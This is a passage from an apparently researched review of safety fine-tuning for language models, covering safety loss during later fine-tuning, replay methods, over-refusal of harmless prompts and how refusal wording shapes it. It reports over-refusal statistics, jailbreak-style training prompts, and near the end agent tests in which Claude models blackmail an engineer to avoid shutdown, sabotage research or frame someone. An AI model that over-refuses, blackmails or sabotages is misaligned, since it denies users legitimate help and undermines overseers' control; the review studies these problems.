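| Safety, then ability | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Ability, then safety | 0.1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Both together | 0.091 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.045 |

The weight moves the same distance in either order, but moving away from the sharper minimum raises the loss ten times as much. Joint training does slightly better than the better order because the weight can settle between the two minima.

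The measurements fit this account fairly well. BBQ and ToxiGenQA ended in much sharper minima than the ability tasks, while SaFeRDialogues had lower curvature and less forgetting. Curvature explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting, but there were only six tasks, and the researchers estimated each curvature from 50 training examples. They also varied the learning rate of the first stage, because earlier research had linked higher rates to flatter minima. A higher rate reduced forgetting for BBQ and SaFeRDialogues but increased it for ToxiGenQA, possibly because training at the lowest rate had not finished.

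### Order tested on refusals

An experiment with actual refusals produced a different kind of forgetting. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three finished models on two datasets, one that trains a model to decline questions it cannot answer from its own knowledge and one that trains it to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless requests that look similar. They trained on the datasets in both orders, and also on the two shuffled together in a single run.

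Each cell gives the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts, then the MMLU score, then the GSM8K maths score.

| Model | Safety last | Safety first | Shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.2% / 61.8 / 66.6 | 74.8% / 46.6 / 35.3 | 16.0% / 55.4 / 52.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.2% / 70.5 / 70.1 | 65.8% / 61.5 / 60.2 | 22.4% / 64.3 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.4% / 69.6 / 51.8 | 84.2% / 60.3 / 45.3 | 35.8% / 62.5 / 46.3 |

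Training order didn't change how often the models refused XSTest's unsafe prompts, which stayed at 100% for Llama and Qwen and 93.5% for Gemma. The safety-first models didn't become more compliant, because the second stage also taught them to refuse. They apparently lost the other part of their safety training, which taught them to answer harmless requests that look dangerous. Son and colleagues also found that the two kinds of refusal correspond to similar directions inside the models, which would help explain why training on one affected the other so strongly.

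Joint training avoided the damage of the worse order but did not match the better one. Compared with training on safety last, it produced only slightly more over-refusal, but it scored 6 to 7 points lower on MMLU and 5 to 14 points lower on maths. The cause is unclear, and the table reports a single model for each condition.

The exact refusal rates may also be unreliable. Before any of this training, Llama 3 reportedly refused only 21% of AdvBench's harmful requests and 26% of XSTest's harmless ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested the same model and found that it complied with 1.2% of the AdvBench requests and refused 4.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Still, the differences between training orders are too large for a change of judge to explain easily.

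### Later training on harmless data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on even ordinary, harmless data such as Alpaca can weaken a safety-trained model's refusals. Mixing in refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset helped only partly. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on Alpaca alone, 31.8% of its answers to harmful requests received the worst rating from GPT-4. Adding 500 safety examples lowered that share to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%.

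Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how damage to safety builds up over several stages of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned finished chat models on code, German summaries and science questions in all six orders, using LoRA and no safety data. The average harmful-compliance rate on HarmBench rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral 7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama 3 8B. Both models ended up less safe in every order.

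The order of the harmless tasks also mattered. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order, and both models were least safe when science questions came last. When science questions came first, they raised Llama's rate to only 10.4%. Ending with code sometimes reversed part of the damage. In one order it lowered Mistral's rate from 72.9% to 57.9%, still above its original 52.1%. A safety test after one stage of fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how safe the model will be after three.

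Safety can erode even when the subject of the training data stays the same. When the researchers split 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained the models on each part in turn, harmful compliance rose by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

### Copying refusals or copying the old model

The main purpose of the experiment was to compare two ways of using the same replayed safety data. Each stage had 5,000 task examples and 500 safety examples (350 refusals and 150 helpful answers to harmless prompts). The researchers trained with the loss

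$$L = \text{CE}\bigl(f_\theta(X), Y\bigr) + \beta\,\text{CE}\bigl(f_\theta(X_r), Y_r\bigr) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}\bigl(f_\theta(X_r), Z_r\bigr)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy (CE) loss on the task examples, which is the negative log-likelihood used in instruction tuning. The second term is supervised replay. It applies the same loss to the replayed prompts *X*ᵣ and their written responses *Y*ᵣ, and β switches it on or off.

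The third term, which α switches on or off, is a form of distillation, or output matching. As the model processes each written response, it gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit, which it converts into a probability. *Z*ᵣ contains the original model's logits, from before training on any of the new tasks. The mean squared error (MSE) penalises the new model for departing from them.

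Suppose the original model refuses a replayed request 80% of the time, and task training has lowered this to 60%. Supervised replay pushes the refusal rate towards 100%, because the loss keeps falling until the rate reaches 100%. Output matching pushes the rate back towards 80% and no further.

The next table gives averages over three task orders. Over-refusal rates are for XSTest and for the hard subset of OR-Bench.

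| Model and training | Harmful compliance | XSTest over-refusal | OR-Bench over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, output matching | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama, tasks only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
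| Llama, supervised replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama, output matching | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Supervised replay cut Mistral's harmful compliance by 51.1 points and raised its over-refusal on OR-Bench by 53.4 points. Output matching cut harmful compliance by only 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by only 5.1. Supervised replay gave Mistral much stronger safety training than it had received before, while output matching mostly preserved the safety behavior it already had.

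The original model already refused every harmful prompt in the replay set, so supervised replay had none of those answers to correct. It still nearly eliminated compliance with other harmful requests. Making the model more certain of its refusals seems to have spread refusal to similar requests, including harmless ones, as the similarity formula predicts.

Output matching preserves a model's existing behavior, including its faults. Mistral kept most of its harmful compliance. Llama still refused nearly three quarters of the OR-Bench prompts, whereas training on the tasks alone had cut its refusal rate to 11.1%. Developers have good reason to use output matching on a model that already behaves well, but it cannot fix one that complies or refuses too much.

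Using both losses on Llama gave nearly the same protection as supervised replay, with less than half the over-refusal on XSTest. Mistral benefited less, as its OR-Bench over-refusal fell by only six points and harmful compliance rose by the same amount. Replacing 100 of the refusals in the replay set with helpful answers, so that it had 250 of each, lowered Mistral's OR-Bench over-refusal more. It fell by 11 and 15 points in the two task orders tested, while harmful compliance rose by 5.5 and 1.2 points.

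Mistral's final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, so a developer who tested only the new skills would have missed both the loss of safety and the over-refusal.

The main contrast is unlikely to be due to chance. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one task order with three random seeds, and the standard deviation in harmful compliance was at most 2.5 points. Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern in one order, although its harmful compliance was low to begin with. The researchers relied on automatic judges and tested only fixed requests, so they do not know how well either method would resist attacks that adapt to the model.

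They also checked whether a model's internal representation of refusal could serve as a warning sign. On Mistral, output matching left the direction associated with refusal almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.976 to the original. Supervised replay rotated it much further, to 0.718, but produced a far safer model, so measuring that direction cannot replace testing the model's answers.

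### When the starting model is already safe

Output matching looks much better when the model has just had strong safety training. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained the base Llama 2 7B model on 10,000 safety examples, half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful, with answers. They then fine-tuned it on maths problems, film reviews or code. For methods that used stored safety data, they supplied an amount equal to 5% of the task data.

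Each cell gives the harmful-compliance rate, then the score on the new task.

| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8 | 6.2% / 95.4 | 46.4% / 20.7 |
| Output matching on stored safety data | 0.5% / 22.0 | 0.7% / 94.4 | 0.5% / 18.9 |
| Gradient projection with stored safety data | 0.9% / 22.6 | 1.6% / 95.4 | 0.4% / 20.7 |
| Matching internal states on task data | 2.7% / 20.4 | 2.1% / 94.5 | 4.3% / 18.9 |
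| Penalty on changing important weights | 44.8% / 23.8 | 1.6% / 92.2 | 8.7% / 8.5 |
| Merging | 16.0% / 22.8 | 2.2% / 90.4 | 9.3% / 14.6 |

Gradient projection is used here to preserve safety during task training, whereas against the alignment tax it is used to preserve capabilities during safety training. It changes a task-training update only if that update would raise the loss on the stored safety examples. Projection and output matching both kept compliance with harmful requests below 2%. Both scored slightly lower than plain fine-tuning on the new tasks, but the differences could be due to chance. On maths, the model trained with output matching solved 14 fewer of the 500 test problems than the one trained with plain fine-tuning.

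Matching internal states keeps the model's last hidden layer close to that of the safety-trained version while the model learns the new task, and it requires no stored safety data. This method was almost as safe but had the lowest maths score of the six.

The weight penalty applies the curvature account. It estimates how sensitive the safety loss is to each weight and penalizes changes to the sensitive ones more heavily. Its poor results on maths and code suggest that knowing which weights matter isn't enough by itself. The method treats each weight separately, so it may miss damage from several weights changing together.

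Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal only in a harder setting, where some of the task data was itself harmful. There, models trained with output matching refused 9–16% of harmless prompts on average across three tests, compared with 1–3% for models trained by matching internal states. The extra refusals may come from replaying safety examples at all.

### How much safety data to replay

A small amount of replay is often enough. In the same harder setting, reducing the stored safety examples from 250 to 50 (about 1% of the task data) raised harmful compliance only from 2.3% to 3.5%. *GR-SAP* chose 10% after finding that larger shares could make models less safe again.

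The quality of the replayed data can matter far more than its share of the training data. *DataRx* added one safety example for every 100 task examples when fine-tuning Llama 3 on seven tasks.

| Safety data added | Harmful compliance, average over seven tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| BeaverTails, chosen at random | 59.2% |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7% |
| Aegis, chosen at random | 7.5% |
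| Aegis, selected | 4.3% |

The selection method finds harmful requests that the model currently handles badly. It compares the internal representation of the model's own answer with that of the refusal in the dataset, and picks the examples where training on the refusal would help most. BeaverTails examples chosen this way modestly protected the model's safety instead of damaging it, though randomly chosen Aegis examples still produced a safer model.

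*GR-SAP* reached a similar conclusion with data that the model generates itself. The finished model writes safety-related requests and answers them, then a second model identifies and rewrites the unsafe answers. At a 10% share, the unedited data barely lowered Llama 3's average harmfulness score, from 6.3% without any safety data to 5.9%. Removing the unsafe answers lowered it to 5.0%, and rewriting them as safe ones lowered it to 0.6%. The requests a model answers unsafely seem to be the most useful to replay, provided the answers are corrected.

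This may also explain the harm from larger shares, which *GR-SAP* attributes to noise. Unsafe answers usually made up less than 10% of the generated data, and the method fills half of the replay set with corrected versions of them only if there are enough. A larger set could therefore contain a higher proportion of requests that the model already handled well.

Self-generated data can apparently replace unpublished safety data. OLMo 2, the only model in the study whose original data are public, had an average harmfulness score of 0.95% without replay, 0.60% with the original data and 0.50% with generated data. This is a weak test because the starting rate was so low, and it doesn't measure over-refusal. With replay, most task scores changed by less than a point, but Mistral's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of understanding pronouns, fell from 82.4% to 73.1%.

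### Learning rate and other settings

Gentler training can preserve safety without any replay. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* used better training settings to cut unsafe responses to about 5% while maintaining performance on the new data. It also kept an exponential moving average of the weights, which smooths out abrupt changes during training. The safety figures come from keyword matching, so the true rates may differ.

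Higher learning rates also led to greater losses in other experiments. Ung and colleagues found more forgetting when the second stage used a higher rate, as the curvature formula would predict if larger steps move the weights further. Qi and colleagues saw greater safety losses with higher rates and smaller batches. In *DataRx*, raising the rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 made safety losses much larger on most tasks but usually improved accuracy on the new task. A developer who tunes the learning rate for task accuracy alone may therefore choose one that damages safety. A low rate doesn't guarantee protection, since Mistral lost a good deal of safety even at 0.00002.

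### Do mixed models stay safe for longer?

None of these studies compares how well post-hoc and mixed models keep their safety during later fine-tuning. Ung and colleagues varied the order of two tasks but did not include joint training. Son and colleagues included joint training but did not train the models further afterward.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a model's original training affects how well its safety survives fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on maths, Alssum and colleagues' Llama 2 complied with 66% of harmful requests, while Llama 3's official chat model in *DataRx* complied with 31%, despite a learning rate four times as high. The two studies used the same judge and two of the same three tests. Meta had trained its chat model in several stages, and on far more than 10,000 safety examples alone. But the models also belong to different generations, and Alssum and colleagues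 trained for three epochs instead of one. Maini and colleagues' better-controlled pretraining experiments show that safety data in an early stage can make refusals last longer, but all their models had the same instruction tuning.

Zong and colleagues' pairs of models would allow a direct test of whether one method's refusals last longer than the other's, because both models in each pair were trained on the same safety set. The test would fine-tune both models on the same harmless tasks, with the same settings and several random seeds. It would also need to track over-refusal, since a model that starts out refusing more can lose more refusals and still look safe.

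Lost safety is fairly easy to restore, at least in simple cases. When Ung and colleagues added a third stage of training, again on the safety task, 5% of the original safety data (a little over 100 examples for ToxiGenQA or BBQ) brought safety accuracy almost back to its earlier level, with only a small loss on the ability task. However, the stage ran for 100 steps, so the model saw each example many times. In a chat model, repeating a small set of refusals this many times could cause over-refusal, which these tasks could not detect.

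## How the content of the safety examples changes refusals

Two safety sets built from the same harmful requests can produce very different amounts of over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) removed the opening apology from 256 training responses and kept the explanation, which raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 39% to 71%. By comparison, Zong and colleagues' post-hoc and retrained models differed by an average of 3.6 percentage points. A strict way of counting refusals may exaggerate Kim and Kim's result, but the effect is still large enough to make comparisons between studies with different safety sets unreliable.

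### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* reports a test of including harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers, in the training data. The test used post-hoc LoRA runs on Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The harmful training prompts were jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get around safety training) from WildJailbreak.

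The researchers chose the prompts by how often the model itself failed on them:

1. They sampled 5,000 harmful prompts and had the model answer each one 64 times.
2. Three classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful.
3. They dropped prompts that never drew a harmful answer, which had little to teach, and the few that always did, which left no safe answer to copy. For the 8B model, 2,388 prompts remained.
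4. They paired each remaining prompt with one of the model's own safe answers.
5. They trained on the half with the highest failure rates, and separately on a random half.

The model answered each harmless look-alike prompt four times. The researchers kept the prompt if at least one answer was not a refusal, and used one of the non-refusals as the target. The mixed runs alternate harmful prompts with look-alikes, with the harmful prompts in the same order as in the runs without look-alikes.

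The table gives results for the 8B model. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for WildJailbreak and the second for WildGuardMix, a similar collection.

| Training data | Harmful prompts answered | Jailbreak-shaped harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% / 3.2% | 22.4% / 20.2% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% / 0.3% | 83.8% / 80.4% |
| Random half | 3.1% / 0.9% | 78.6% / 74.3% |
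| Hardest half + look-alikes | 5.1% / 2.9% | 49.0% / 51.2% |
| Random half + look-alikes | 7.9% / 4.4% | 30.0% / 39.8% |

Adding one harmless look-alike for each harmful prompt cut refusals of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks from 74–84% to 30–51%. Compliance with harmful prompts on WildJailbreak rose by 3.0 points with the hardest half and 4.8 points with the random half. The 3B model showed the same pattern but still refused 52–72% of the harmless prompts.

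On WildGuardMix, however, the 8B model trained on the random half with look-alikes answered slightly more of the harmful prompts than the original model did and refused twice as many of the harmless ones.

Training for the same number of steps on ordinary harmless prompts raised refusals of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks by at most 10 points. Most of the over-refusal therefore came from the harmful examples rather than from fine-tuning in general.

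The formula for how refusal spreads predicts that look-alikes will help, because they resemble the requests at risk and the model already refuses some of them. Before training, 17.5% of the 8B model's responses to look-alikes were refusals.

The formula may also explain why the hardest prompts caused more over-refusal than the random ones in the mixed runs. A prompt the model fails 50% of the time pushes it towards refusal about ten times as hard as one it fails 5% of the time.

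No run combined the harmful prompts with ordinary harmless ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether look-alikes work better than general data. Xue and colleagues' results with harmless rewrites suggest that they do.

Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones should also be useful in mixed retraining, and Meta's developers put similar borderline prompts into Llama 3's main training mix. Selecting harmful prompts by difficulty is harder to do in mixed retraining because it requires a model that already answers requests. But a developer could measure the finished model's failures and then retrain from the earlier weights.

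### The apology and the explanation

Kim and Kim changed the responses in the safety examples but kept the requests the same. In a small version of mixed retraining, they trained four pretrained models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. They trained for ten epochs with a memory-saving form of LoRA.

Another language model first rewrote every safety response to open with one refusal, followed by at least two sentences of explanation, and then produced the variants. For a request about counterfeiting money, the refusal-only response is a single apologetic sentence. The explanation-only response says the activity is illegal and describes the penalties, but doesn't state that the model won't help. A specific explanation names counterfeiting, while a generic one mentions only "this kind of behavior".

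The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. OKTest is another set of harmless prompts with dangerous-looking words, and MaliciousInstruct, like AdvBench, contains plain harmful requests.

| Training response | Harmless XSTest answered | Harmless OKTest answered | AdvBench answered | MaliciousInstruct answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal in the middle | 58% | 52% | 3% | 3% |
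| Refusal at the end | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Refusal only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Explanation only, specific | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |
| Explanation only, generic | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |

Moving the refusal away from the start recovered about 20 points on XSTest, and removing the refusal entirely recovered another 11. Naming the requested action in the explanation helped further. A generic explanation could follow almost any request, so it doesn't identify what is wrong with a particular one.

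The gap widened as Kim and Kim added more safety examples. The next table gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama answered. The safety shares are calculated from the example counts.

| Safety examples | Safety share | Refusal only | Refusal, then explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20% | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 33% | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 24% | 36% | 71% |
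| 2,048 | 67% | 16% | 35% | 70% |

After training on 256 bare refusals, the model already refused 97% of AdvBench requests, so more examples could improve safety only slightly. After training on 2,048, it answered only 40 of the 250 harmless prompts. When the safety examples contained only explanations, increasing their number eightfold barely changed over-refusal.

The other models followed the pattern less closely. Between the smallest and largest safety sets, the share of harmless prompts that explanation-only models answered fell from 65% to 54% for Qwen 2.5 and from 68% to 60% for Gemma 2. With the largest set, the refusal-only models answered far fewer, 20% for Qwen 2.5 and 40% for Gemma 2.

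### Why a stock opening might cause over-refusal

The advantage of explanations isn't due to their length. When Kim and Kim cut each explanation in the safety examples to its first sentence, about the length of a bare refusal, Llama answered 74% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

Repetition seems to matter more. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation lowered the answer rate from 71% to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Replacing the standard refusal with 15 different wordings raised the rate from 39% to 55%. Varied wording helped less on other models. It left Gemma's rate at 44% and raised Mistral's compliance with AdvBench requests from 1% to 10%.

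A plausible mechanism is that when all the safety examples begin with the same stock phrase, each training step makes that phrase more likely after any similar request. Once the model has written the phrase, it completes the refusal. Explanations start in different ways, so the model has less shared wording to copy.

Measurements of first-token entropy fit this account. Entropy is zero when a model is certain of its next token and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. On AdvBench requests, Llama's first-token entropy was 0.04 after training on refusals with explanations and 1.11 after training on explanations alone.

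Models can also learn to associate the opening with particular words. Kim and Kim added the refusal only to the roughly 51 training responses whose requests contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless prompts containing it, down from 88%. Adding refusals for other words left that rate at 88–90%. In all 20 combinations of five words and four models, the version trained on refusals for a given word had the lowest or joint-lowest answer rate for it. Each rate is based on only 50 prompts, but results this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance.

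### How much depends on the judge?

For harmless prompts, Kim and Kim used a judge model that counts a response as a refusal if it contains any apology, disclaimer or ethical caution, even if the response goes on to give the information. One such response apologises for having no physical abilities and then gives tips on scoring a goal in football.

Models trained to open with an apology probably write more responses like this, so the rule could make the gap between the training formats look larger. The judge agreed well with human raters, but the researchers checked this only on responses from an explanation-only model, which should be less likely to apologise. With a looser judge, that model's answer rate on XSTest was 81% instead of 71%. The researchers don't report the looser judge's results for the models trained with refusals.

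An and colleagues' results also suggest that the strict rule matters. They used the same source of refusals as Kim and Kim, a similar amount of Alpaca data and three of the same pretrained models. With 200 refusals, An and colleagues' models refused 26% of harmless XSTest prompts on average, compared with 51–63% for Kim and Kim's models trained on refusals with explanations.

Training only on explanations appears to reduce safety only slightly. On MaliciousInstruct, explanation-only models complied with up to 12% of requests, depending on the model and the amount of data, while refusal-only models complied with no more than 2%. But when GPT-5.1 judged the models trained on 256 safety examples, the explanation-only models complied with at most 2%. On four harder safety tests, Llama and Mistral were safer after explanation-only training than after refusal-only training, with average compliance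 of 20% versus 25% for Llama and 15% versus 27% for Mistral.

Neither format was consistently better for general ability. Qwen's maths score was 12.7 points lower with explanations alone than with refusals alone, while Gemma's was 6.7 points higher. Developers who train on explanations alone would need to stop using keyword matching to detect refusals, because these models can decline a harmful request without using the usual refusal phrases.

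### An explanation before the refusal

A developer who wants to keep an explicit refusal can put the reasoning before it. In *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 15 pretrained models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,800 Alpaca examples and 200 safety examples. In one version, the safety responses were ordinary refusals. In two others, a short comment on the request came before the refusal, written by the pretrained model in one version and by GPT-4 in the other.

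The table gives averages over the 15 models, calculated from the published results.

| Safety responses | Harmless XSTest answered | Harmless OR-Bench answered | Harmful XSTest answered | MaliciousInstruct answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 74% | 51% | 3% | 4% |
| Model's own comment, then refusal | 85% | 60% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4's comment, then refusal | 91% | 65% | 4% | 4% |

The models' own comments and GPT-4's comments both reduced over-refusal on both tests for every model, and general ability changed little. GPT-4's comments reduced over-refusal more, with almost no loss of safety, while the models' own comments slightly increased compliance with harmful requests.

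The result agrees with Kim and Kim's finding that a refusal does less damage at the end of a response than at the start. But the two studies' answer rates are not comparable, because Si and colleagues searched for refusal phrases and then had people review the responses, and safety examples made up 10% of their data, compared with 20% or more in Kim and Kim's.

Llama 2 7B over-refused less as the share of safety examples that included a comment rose. With an even split between examples with and without a comment, it gave some half-hearted answers. For example, when asked how to kill a Python process, the model first advised against it and then suggested restarting the computer.

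After training with GPT-4's comments, the larger model refused fewer harmless XSTest prompts than the smaller one in the Llama 2 family, but more in the Llama 3 and 3.1 families. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered 96% of these prompts and the 7-billion one 92%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 3.1 models answered 88% and 86%, and both 8-billion ones answered 92%. Si and colleagues conclude that larger models refuse less after this training because they reason better, but only the Llama 2 results fit that pattern. The larger models did gain slightly more from the comments, though they had refused more to begin with.

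### Partial answers instead of refusals

Some developers have moved away from treating every request as one to fulfil or refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to offer explanations and safer alternatives. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach that OpenAI adopted for GPT-5.

They object that refusal training makes a model judge the intent behind a request, when the danger lies in the answer. They used two different wordings to ask o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. It answered one request in full and refused the other.

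Safe-completion training has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. The supervised examples show three kinds of response:

- a full answer, when the request is harmless
- general guidance without operational detail, when a full answer would be risky
- a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives, when even a partial answer would be unsafe.

In reinforcement learning, one model scores the safety *s* of each response from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness *h*. The reward is their product:

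$$r = h \cdot s$$

Useful alternatives and well-explained refusals count as helpful, so a response can score well on helpfulness without doing what the user asked. The invented scores below illustrate this for a risky request.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, dangerous answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
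| General answer without dangerous detail | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Here, a bare refusal scores little higher than the dangerous answer, so training favours answers that say as much as is safe. A reward for refusing correctly would instead give a bare refusal the maximum score.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe overall on harmless and malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, although the researchers think the additional failures were mostly less serious.

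The new version also scored higher on helpfulness, but the scale gives more points to refusals that include advice. A bare refusal gets 1 out of 4, a response with safety advice gets 2, and one with concrete alternatives gets 3. The gain of more than one point on malicious prompts therefore mainly reflects the advice the model had learned to add to its refusals. The gains on harmless and dual-use prompts were small but statistically significant.

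Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, compared the safe-completion and refusal-trained versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

None of these results is an over-refusal rate. A test on 620 prompts related to biological risks included some harmless ones to measure over-refusal, but the published averages combine them with the dangerous ones. Across all 620 prompts, safety was the same for both versions and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

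The safety training in this experiment was part of a full pipeline of supervised and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't exactly match either post-hoc fine-tuning or mixed retraining. A developer could use the supervised examples in either kind of run, but may get a smaller effect from the examples alone, because most of the change from OpenAI's earlier method is in the reward.

### Teaching reasons instead of cases

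Explanations can also affect whether safety training carries over to situations unlike the training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic using tests in which a model acts as an agent and can misbehave. In one, it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets, so these were post-hoc runs. The misbehaviour rate is the average over the three tests.

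| Training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More situations with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

In the first dataset, the model always resisted the temptation, yet training on thousands of such examples had only a modest effect. For the second, the researchers gave the model an extra instruction while it wrote its responses, such as to think carefully about its role and respect human decisions, then removed the instruction before training. The model behaved well in both datasets, but its responses in the second more often explained why it acted as it did.

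The advice dataset looks much less like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. Training on it still worked as well as training on the largest test-like dataset, with less than 1/28 of the data, and the resulting model did better on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude rewrote each one to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

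The second dataset gives the clearer evidence about the effect of reasons, because its situations are of the same kind as those in the first. The advice data differ in several ways, including subject matter and rewriting, so reasons alone may not explain their advantage.

Kutasov and colleagues measured harmful actions, not refusals of harmful requests, and report no over-refusal rate for these models. A model could avoid blackmail by becoming more cautious about everything. Their results support the idea that training on reasons helps good behaviour generalise, but only the experiments on pretrained models show that it also reduces over-refusal.

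In other runs in the same study, the researchers started with a pretrained model and trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, then on ordinary chat data. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. So material that explains the reasons for good behaviour can help both before and after instruction tuning.

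### Moving a format from one procedure to the other

Nobody has tested explanation-only responses in post-hoc fine-tuning. Kim and Kim chose pretrained models to avoid the effects of earlier instruction tuning, and Si and colleagues did the same. An instruction-tuned model usually has a stock refusal, and a short run on explanations might not replace it. The training could even strengthen that refusal by making the model more likely to treat similar requests as dangerous without teaching it a different way to begin its response.

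The format of the refusals may also explain some of the over-refusal in two earlier studies of mixed retraining, by Bianchi and colleagues and by An and colleagues. Both trained models on responses from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. Kim and Kim found that 1,922 of its 2,163 responses refuse first and then explain the refusal, the format that caused the most over-refusal in Llama at the smallest dose. Format doesn't confound Zong and colleagues' comparison of two methods, because both methods used the same responses.
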